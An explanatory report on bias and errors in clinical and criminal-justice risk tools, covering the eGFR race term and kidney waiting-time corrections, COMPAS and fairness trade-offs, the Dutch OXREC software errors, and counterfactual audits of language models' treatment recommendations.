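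*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) includes an audit, on 9,806 patients, of a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients who died above those who survived, was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 but 0.85 for those aged 80 or over, who were also the most likely to die. Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual death rates, was off by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown. The researchers marked both groups for recalibration before any clinical use. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the audit included only 895 Black patients and made many comparisons.

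Poverty can affect a model's accuracy as much as race can. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, describes asthma models whose error rate was 35% higher for the poorest quarter of children than for better-off children. One reason was that 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the others. The same review describes a model of patients' social risks that performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, so such gaps are not inevitable.

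*A Scoping Review of Racial Bias Mechanisms and Mitigation Frameworks* mentions a program that searches medical notes for signs of opioid misuse. The program missed more cases among Black patients, but recalibration reduced the disparity.

Developers often do not look for such gaps. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers, gathered in November 2023, on models for heart disease and COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, so a hospital that adopts one of these models cannot learn from the original paper whether the model is biased.

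### The race term in kidney tests

The clearest evidence of harm to patients concerns the kidney-function formula mentioned earlier, which does not use machine learning. Laboratories use it to estimate how fast the kidneys filter the blood, based on the level of creatinine, a waste product. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function.

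In 1999 researchers added a race term to the eGFR formula. According to WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant*, they relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about differences in creatinine levels. Many laboratories then reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The race term raised a Black patient's eGFR by about 16% to 18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

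The race term mattered most near a cut-off. In the United States, patients with advanced kidney disease can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have identical blood tests that give an eGFR of 18 without the race term. The race term multiplies the Black patient's result by 1.16, raising it to about 21, so only the White patient can start to build up waiting time.

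If both patients' blood tests had given 16, the Black patient's adjusted result would have been about 18.6, and both would have qualified. With a 16% adjustment, the race term changed eligibility only for Black patients whose unadjusted result was between about 17 and 20. But people with gradually failing kidneys pass through that range, and because of the race term, Black patients had to wait until their unadjusted result fell to about 17 to qualify.

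A study described in DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* estimated the median length of this delay at half a year, based on how fast patients' eGFR was falling. This is a potential delay, because some of the patients would have been unsuitable for a transplant anyway.

Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) reports a comparison of real patients, in which Black patients whose eGFR was calculated as if they were not Black joined the waiting list sooner. They did not reach the stage of needing dialysis or a transplant any earlier or later. The race term in the eGFR calculation therefore seems to have affected access to a transplant, not the course of the disease.

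In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the problem, and in 2021 they recommended a new formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* records that in June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets transplant rules, required race-neutral calculations for new registrations on the waiting list.

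The change is still incomplete elsewhere in medicine. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free eGFR in decisions about medication. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools.

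### Giving back lost waiting time

The 2022 rule did not help Black patients who were already on the list and had joined it late. In December 2022 the OPTN's board voted to make hospitals identify these patients and backdate their waiting time. The requirement took effect on 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Time on the list counts towards a patient's priority, so an earlier date can lead to an earlier transplant.

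Hospitals needed an old blood test showing that the patient would have qualified under a race-free formula. WHYY reports that staff often worked evenings and weekends to search records from family doctors, kidney specialists and dialysis units. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. By April 2024, 109 of them had received extra waiting time, and 104 could not receive it because their laboratory records were missing. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. A remedy that depends on old test results is likely to do least for people who had little early care.

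A national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that 21,119 candidates had their waiting times corrected between January 2023 and June 2025 (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). The median credit was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. Of these candidates, 7,484 received a kidney during the study (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), though some of them would have received one without the credit.

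Khazanchi and colleagues estimated the policy's effect by comparing transplant rates before and after it began, using data on 181,314 candidates. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly, which makes a general rise in transplants an unlikely explanation. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from living donors, which also suggests that the policy had an effect, because these donors usually choose the recipient and time on the list matters little. But the race-free formula for new registrations had been introduced only months earlier, and a before-and-after study cannot fully separate the effects of the two reforms.

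In the study, the estimated transplant rate for non-Black candidates rose by 0.6 per 1,000 listings, a change that was not statistically significant. Kidneys are scarce, so extra transplants for Black candidates could have meant fewer for others. If every additional kidney had otherwise gone to a non-Black candidate, the rate for non-Black candidates would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings, though a loss of that size could be hard to detect.

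After the initial jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. The rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the end of the policy's one-off correction probably doesn't fully explain the decline. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the policy had made up for a historical wrong and that getting onto the list remains the main obstacle.

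The OPTN has since made the duty to correct waiting times a continuing one, and updated requirements have been in force since 10 September 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). Patients have also gone to court. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to proceed with a discrimination suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which he blames for delaying his transplant (Law360, *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*). That month another federal judge was considering whether a suit against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital could proceed as a class action on behalf of patients nationwide (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). UNOS has argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function scores (Law360,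 *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

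## What has been documented in courts, prisons and probation?

Researchers could test the American care-management score against how ill patients turned out to be. Courts and probation services lack an equally good test, because they have records of arrests rather than offences and cannot observe what the people they detain would have done if released.

These limits complicate the best-known dispute about bias in criminal justice, over the American court score COMPAS. They matter less for the Dutch probation score OXREC, because inspectors could compare its software with the published formula and find mistakes without knowing who had reoffended.

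### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, the scores informed decisions about bond, the money a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years.

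The data ProPublica released with the article give the following counts for Black and White defendants. Scores of 5 or more count as higher risk.

| | Charged again, higher risk | Charged again, lower risk | Not charged again, higher risk | Not charged again, lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 532 | 805 | 990 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 505 | 461 | 349 | 1,139 | 2,454 |

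The score was wrong about equally often for Black and White defendants, but the type of error differed. Among defendants who faced no new charge, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants had a higher-risk score (false positives). Among those who did face a new charge, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants had a lower-risk score (false negatives).

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Its researchers replied that Black and White defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at similar rates. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with such scores faced new charges. Corbett-Davies, Goel and two colleagues reported in the Washington Post in October 2016 that, among defendants who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of White defendants reoffended.

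Both sets of percentages are correct. ProPublica applied the standard of equal error rates, while Northpointe, in its reply, used a standard close to calibration.

Angwin and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare defendants of the same age and sex, with similar criminal histories and later offending. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for crime in general, and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime. COMPAS does not use race as an input, but it draws on a long questionnaire that includes questions about matters such as arrests in the family, and the answers could act as proxies for race. The remaining gap does not prove that the scores overstate Black defendants' risk, because the scores can still be calibrated if the answers help to predict rearrest equally well in both groups.

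ProPublica's data also contain an error. Matias Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied their two-year limit only to people without new charges, so they kept too many reoffenders. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error inflates the positive predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

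### Why both sides could be right

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, Chouldechova (2016) derived an equation that shows why a tool can rarely satisfy both standards when base rates differ.

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN reoffend. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.

If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, six correct flags come with four wrong ones. Multiplying the correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

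FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two terms are the same for both. The first term differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must also differ.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend (40%). In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend (about 17%).

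A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17%, but only with a trade-off. If the PPV stays at 60%, the tool must miss 74% of the people in that group who reoffend, instead of 40%. If the tool still misses 40%, its PPV in that group must rise to 78%, and flagged people in the first group are then more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the second.

The same equation can be used to estimate how much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County came from different base rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants faced new charges. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR in both groups, equal to the averages for all these defendants, the false positive rates would have been about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The gap would have been roughly 16 percentage points, compared with the actual 21.

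Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that take many values. They asked whether a score calibrated in each group could also have the same average in both groups among reoffenders, and likewise among non-reoffenders.

These two averages are a for people who reoffend and b for people who do not. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect score, which gives every reoffender 100% and everyone else 0%.

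Both results are arithmetic, and Chouldechova's equation also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into two groups without software. Neither result settles which standard a court should prefer. The choice depends partly on what happens to people with high scores, as the earlier comparison of jail with a text-message reminder showed.

### Arrests are not offences

The argument so far relies on recorded base rates, for which ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new charges rather than new crimes. If the police are more likely to catch one group's offenders, both sets of figures contain the same error, and neither side can detect it by recalculating.

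In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, suppose these are rates of rearrest, and that the police catch everyone who reoffends in the first group but only three in four in the second, whether or not the tool flagged them. Then 400 people in the second group reoffended, although only 300 were rearrested. Of the 300 people flagged in that group, 240 reoffended. A flag therefore means an 80% risk of reoffending in the second group and 60% in the first, so the tool understates the second group's risk even though it seemed calibrated. The second group's actual false positive rate is 10%, not 17%, so the gap in false positive rates between the groups is also wider than it looked.

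Nobody knows what share of offenders escape arrest, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate reoffending in their study of neighbourhood data. The problem is probably greatest for minor offences. Angwin and colleagues counted charges such as driving with an expired licence, which depend heavily on where the police stop cars.

A developer could reduce the problem by predicting only serious violence, which the police are more likely to hear about. But violent crime is rarer, so a larger share of the flags will usually be wrong. In Broward County, only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as at risk of committing a violent crime were later charged with one.

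### OXREC and the swapped formulas

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service on suspects and convicted offenders. They estimate the risk of reoffending and recommend conditions that might reduce it, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain area. OXREC has been a compulsory part of this work since 2018. Officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an investigation report published in February 2026 by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid).

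An officer enters thirteen facts about a person, including age, sex, work, education and drug misuse. The software calculates the probability of reoffending within one year and within two. It labels a person's general risk low if the probability is below 30%, medium between 30% and 50%, and high above 50%. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

The inspectors compared the program's code with the formula that the developers at Oxford University had published. The probation service had swapped the calculations for people in detention and people outside it. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for people outside detention, including some unconvicted suspects.

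A second mistake cancelled out the first for some prisoners. The software treated those who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, it applied the prisoners' formula to them, which was the right one.

The software also gave drug misuse too little weight in the calculation of general reoffending, 0.512 instead of 0.571, so it underestimated drug users' risk. And it left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which raises the risk in the original formula. The Dutch data for testing the tool contained no information about such illness, so the software assumed that nobody had it. Officers could not enter psychosis even when they knew that a suspect had it.

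The inspectors estimated the combined effect by running about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the intended formula and the probation service's version. The table shows how often the resulting risk category differed.

| Type of reoffending | Same category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

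For general reoffending, the service's version gave too low a probability in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. When it gave too high a probability, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. Errors in the violence score were much smaller, because its formulas for prisoners and others differ less.

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid wrote in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that the mistakes led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. The underlying figure is 21% of possible combinations of answers, not of real cases. The simulation gave rare and common combinations equal weight, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

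The comparison counted an estimate as wrong if it differed from the intended formula's result, whether or not the person later reoffended. The simulation also counted the omission of migration background as a flaw, although the probation service had left it out on purpose to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity. Everyone instead received the same value, 30.75% of the weight for a person with a migration background, because 30.75% of the prisoners in the developers' data had one. The 21% therefore includes both software mistakes and the effect of this deliberate omission, and the published results do not separate them.

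The swapped formulas and the wrong weight are nevertheless proven errors. Because of them, people outside detention received higher scores than the developers intended, while prisoners, drug users and people with psychosis tended to receive lower ones. A low score can protect a suspect from being treated harshly, but it can expose other people to danger. It might also harm the suspect if the officer then sees less need to recommend treatment.

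### A Swedish model in Dutch offices

OXREC would not have been a good fit for the Netherlands even with correct software. Its developers had based the formula on data from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch probation service also applied it to suspects and to convicted people who had never been in prison.

Before introducing the tool, the service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The tool greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers lowered everyone's result by a constant factor. This can correct the average, but the tool's weights still reflect what distinguished reoffenders from others in Sweden. If a factor matters less in the Netherlands than in Sweden, people with that factor still get too high a score.

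The tool also ranked people less well in the Netherlands, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75 in Sweden. One possible reason is that the Dutch test defined eleven of the thirteen inputs differently. For example, people counted as employed in the Swedish data if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children.

Training material nevertheless encouraged officers to trust the score. A podcast for staff said their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. OXREC's AUC of 0.68 is better than the 0.5 of a coin toss, but Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid describes performance at that level as limited. The 0.68 also came from the developers' test, not from the faulty program that officers were using.

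Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons. Their final judgment matched it in 78% of cases, but this figure does not measure how often they would have reached the same judgment without it. The software displayed the score just before asking for that judgment and automatically copied the score into the officer's report. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OXREC estimate. All referred to general reoffending, the prediction that the errors affected most.

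### Neighbourhood, income and a warning from 2020

Another problem is that OXREC uses a neighbourhood score and the person's income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which monitors equal treatment, classifies both as likely proxies for race or nationality. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck had already warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some areas have many residents with a migration background.

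The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score reflected socio-economic status. Neither reply addressed Van Dijck's point, since a measure of socio-economic status can also carry information about ethnicity. The inspectors found that the service had since taken no steps to measure, prevent or reduce possible discrimination. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest probation organisation, said the service had taken the warning "very seriously", according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). She added that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant.

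The institute's rules require more than relevance. An organisation that uses such inputs must show that they substantially improve the predictions, that it has no reasonable alternative, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. It must also continuously monitor the tool's quality. The probation service had never compared OXREC's accuracy with and without the two inputs. It had said that the neighbourhood score changed the probability by an average of only 0 to 2 percentage points. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid inferred from this that the score probably adds little accuracy, and concluded that the current use of the two inputs was prohibited.

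That is a legal conclusion about missing justification. The inspectors did not measure whether people with a migration background received worse scores than others with the same risk, so indirect discrimination by OXREC remains possible but unproven. A small average effect does not rule this out, because one or two points can move a person near a boundary into a higher category. To find out, the service would have to compare predictions with actual reoffending in each group and consider how evenly the police detect offences.

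The government has not decided to remove the inputs. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend’*, the state secretary for justice told parliament that income and neighbourhood are statistically related to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic (Van Bruggen, 2026). The probation service will delete an input only if it leads to an unjustified distinction. But a correlation with recorded reoffending is weak evidence that an input is justified, because heavier policing of poor areas can produce that correlation.

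### The pause, and what nobody can reconstruct

The inspectorate informed the probation service and the justice ministry of its first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The government told parliament that the service could not have paused OXREC earlier because many officers needed new working arrangements to keep up the quality of their advice (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

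During the pause, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check their judgment. The service plans to bring OXREC back once it has made all the improvements, because the government believes responsible use makes advice more efficient and consistent. The government set out this plan in its response to the inspectors, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), and promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026.

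Van Bruggen answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsh punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. That answer offers little reassurance, because the government also says nobody can establish whether the faults changed an officer's advice, let alone a court's decision. Westerik told Dutch television that she could not rule out wrongful early releases or longer sentences, but thought them very unlikely.

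The service may still be able to measure part of the damage. The inspectors noted that it could have retrained OXREC on the data it had collected since 2018. If those records are complete enough, the service could also run the correct formula on them to find out how many people were put in the wrong category and which groups they came from. This would replace the simulation's 21% with a figure for actual cases, though it would not show what each officer would otherwise have advised.

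### Tools without evidence for Indigenous prisoners

Dutch probation officers also use three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no software errors in the individual tools, and none of their inputs is on the human rights institute's list of suspect variables. But the probation service had no evidence that two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, work for Dutch offenders. Researchers had tested the third, STATIC-99R, on Dutch data from 1995 to 2002, but had not checked its calibration.

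The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar gap in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One was the Static-99, the predecessor of the STATIC-99R. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown them to be reliable for Indigenous prisoners.

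A majority of the court held that the Correctional Service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners is accurate. The service had known of the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without doing research to resolve it. A tool that overstates an Indigenous prisoner's risk could keep him in stricter security, limit his access to programmes and reduce his chance of parole.

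The court declared that the service had breached its duty, but it did not ban the tools. The declaration meant that the service could keep using them only if it investigated whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The court rejected Ewert's claims that the tools' use violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality, for lack of evidence that they overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

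To do the research that the court asked for, the service could follow Indigenous and other prisoners after release and check whether the scores are calibrated for both groups. But the researchers would need enough Indigenous prisoners for a reliable comparison, and they would face the same problem with arrest records as in Florida.

### Scores that settle parole or security level

In the cases described so far, a judge or an officer could depart from the score. Louisiana no longer allows this for many parole decisions. The state's prison system rates prisoners with a tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Under a law in force since August 2024, prisoners who could otherwise apply for parole may do so only if TIGER rates them as low risk. The parole board cannot hear the other prisoners' cases, even if it disagrees with the rating.

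In April 2025 Verite News and ProPublica reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who lost his eligibility for parole because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. The tool relies on facts about a prisoner's past, such as criminal record, work history and age at first arrest. It gives no credit for completing courses or for conduct in prison. A parole board could weigh Alexander's blindness against his record, but under the new law the board does not hear his case.

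For such prisoners, TIGER is no longer a decision aid in the sense used here, because no professional makes the decision. Louisiana law has made a cut-off score binding, so a prisoner loses his hearing if his result is a false positive.

Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, recounts that the ProPublica investigation raised concerns about racial and socio-economic disparities in the data behind the scores. Those concerns are plausible, because age at first arrest depends partly on policing, and work history partly on the local supply of jobs. But they don't measure TIGER's errors. That would require a count like the one from Broward County, based on people whom TIGER rated before the law took effect and whom the state released.

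Michigan plans to use a new scoring tool to assign prisoners to security levels, which determine how freely they can move and which activities and courses they can join. The state developed the tool with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, and a pilot in selected men's prisons was due to start on 1 December 2026. State officials expect the tool to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the present system, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure. They also did not specify there which facts the tool uses, whether staff can override its classification or how the state will check for bias.

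## Do language models stereotype patients and clients?

In a counterfactual audit, researchers give a language model the same case more than once, changing only a detail such as the person's race, to see whether its answer changes. They have found large differences between groups in some tasks and none in others. In recent models, homelessness or a disparaging phrase in the notes seems to affect the answers more than race does.

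### How a counterfactual audit works

The researcher starts with cases that don't reveal the person's group. She makes several copies of each case and adds one detail to each copy, so that one describes a 38-year-old Black woman and another a 38-year-old White man. The model then answers the same question about every copy, usually by choosing from fixed options. The symptoms and test results are identical, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the added detail.

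Researchers commonly compare the answers in two ways. One is to calculate the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the group changes. The other is to compare group averages, such as the shares of Black and White patients whom the model would admit to hospital.

A disparity found this way may still be justified. For example, a young woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man does not.

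### The noise floor

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The noise floor is how often a model's answer changes when someone reruns the same case.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system's answers changed when it was given the same case again. The system used Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients. They ran every case ten times and compared the answers from every pair of runs. The answers differed in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the model had no criteria to follow. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

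If swapping the patient's race changed 10% of this system's answers, that would be weak evidence of bias, because about 8.7% would have changed even without the swap.

A flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence of fairness either. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller for a White patient 50% of the time and for an otherwise identical Black patient 60% of the time. Two runs of the White patient's case will differ 50% of the time, and so will one run for each patient (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). The flip rate equals the noise floor, even though the model recommends the painkiller more often for the Black patient.

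Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula for the expected flip rate. If the model answers yes with probability p for one group and q for the other, the rate is the average of the two groups' noise floors plus (q − p)². A difference of 10 percentage points between p and q therefore adds only one percentage point to the flip rate.

The direction of the changes is more informative. In 1,000 cases like the painkiller example, the model would recommend the drug only for the Black patient about 300 times and only for the White patient about 200 times. Random variation alone would split those 500 changes about evenly. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing for this imbalance, but the test can miss biases that cancel out because they run in opposite directions in different cases.

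Researchers can also reduce the noise. Setting "temperature", which controls a model's randomness, to zero made three of four models on the researchers' own computer give the same answer every time. A model accessed through an outside company's service still sometimes gave contradictory answers. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the noise in the Claude system.

### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

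Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest audits of medical recommendations in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's social background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for patients with low or middle incomes. The review describes a sixfold to sevenfold excess in recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after statistical correction for the large number of comparisons.

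The effects differed greatly in size in an earlier version of the study, which used 500 cases and 23 groups (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*). GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless patients than for the same patients with no stated background. Effects on urgency were much smaller. Averaged over all the models, describing a patient as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender added fewer than two "urgent" answers per 100 cases.

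Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because it would not shift recommendations for one group in the same direction across hundreds of cases. Omar and colleagues also reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this shows the averages were stable, but individual answers may still have changed often.

Some of the differences may be justified. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to justify giving a patient with chest pain a psychiatric assessment because the patient is gay. The comparison with patients of no stated background also doesn't show whether a model is reacting to a particular group or to the fact that an emergency note mentions sexual orientation at all.

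### Pain ratings and opioids

Another large audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found no such pattern. It tested 24 configurations of 17 models in November 2026. A configuration is one model with particular settings, such as with or without step-by-step reasoning. Young and Matthews chose pain because clinicians have often undertreated it in minority patients.

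The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Six of the cases were the researchers' own, and 50 came from Q-Pain, a set written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man or woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some versions stated the patient's race, and others implied it with a name. Young and Matthews compared each identity with a White man in the same case. They used the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, when the model supported it.

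Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With that many tests, some cross the threshold by chance, so researchers apply a correction that requires stronger evidence. None of the 25 was still significant after this correction. When the correction covered only the comparisons within each configuration, six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients. Changing the patient's identity changed an answer about as often as asking the same question again.

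Finding no difference does not prove that there is none, so Young and Matthews also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. On the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out any difference in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. For the least certain comparisons, a gap of up to 16 percentage points remained possible, or about 20 points with only the six other cases. A model could therefore offer opioids to one group noticeably less often without this audit detecting it.

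The audit also cannot show how models behave when a doctor should refuse an opioid, because the clinician's answer to all 50 Q-Pain cases was to offer a low dose. Unfounded suspicion of drug-seeking might matter most in cases where the doctor should refuse.

The audit also shows how easily a researcher who tests only one name per group could mistake the effect of that name for racial bias. When names were the only clue to identity, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on average, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

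### Why the two audits disagree

The two studies conflict less on race than they seem to, because part of the disagreement is statistical. Both teams corrected for multiple comparisons, but Omar and colleagues had far more cases and could detect a shift of less than two percentage points. A racial effect that small could be present in the pain audit's opioid decisions without reaching significance.

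The studies also tested different groups. Omar and colleagues found some of their largest effects for homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, whom the pain audit did not include. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 audit of emergency triage by Jarrett and colleagues that found a similar pattern. In that audit, homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

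How much a model stereotypes probably also depends on the task. Whether someone needs a mental health assessment is a matter of judgment, while a broken thigh bone on an X-ray leaves little doubt that the patient is in pain. In the Q-Pain cases, the clinical details accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the models' pain ratings, leaving little for the patient's identity to explain.

Newer models may also be less biased. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* found that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, added biased or invented details to 16 of 200 patient reports, including a safari trip to South Africa for Black men. But the age of the model cannot be the whole explanation. In 2024, a team led by Cameron Young found that race and sex had no effect on opioid recommendations by GPT-4 and Gemini, which are about as old as the models Omar and colleagues tested.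 This suggests that much of the difference came from the task.

The way researchers signal a patient's group is the least likely explanation. Both teams stated the group explicitly, and Young and Matthews also found no disadvantage for minority patients when they signalled it only through names. They did not test other clues, such as dialect or address.

Repeating the emergency audit on current models, with the same four questions and all 32 backgrounds, would separate the effect of newer models from the effect of the task.

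### The wording of the notes

Doctors sometimes write about patients in ways that suggest doubt or contempt. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording affects nine language models. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions (sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia). The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with language that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. For example, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting" that he does in the altered one.

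The models chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 (the least care) to 100 (the most comprehensive care). All nine models tended to recommend less care when given the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence produced a significant change, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment.

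The researchers also varied each patient's name, age, gender and race. For sickle cell disease, they varied sexual orientation instead of race. Wording affected treatment far more than any demographic trait did.

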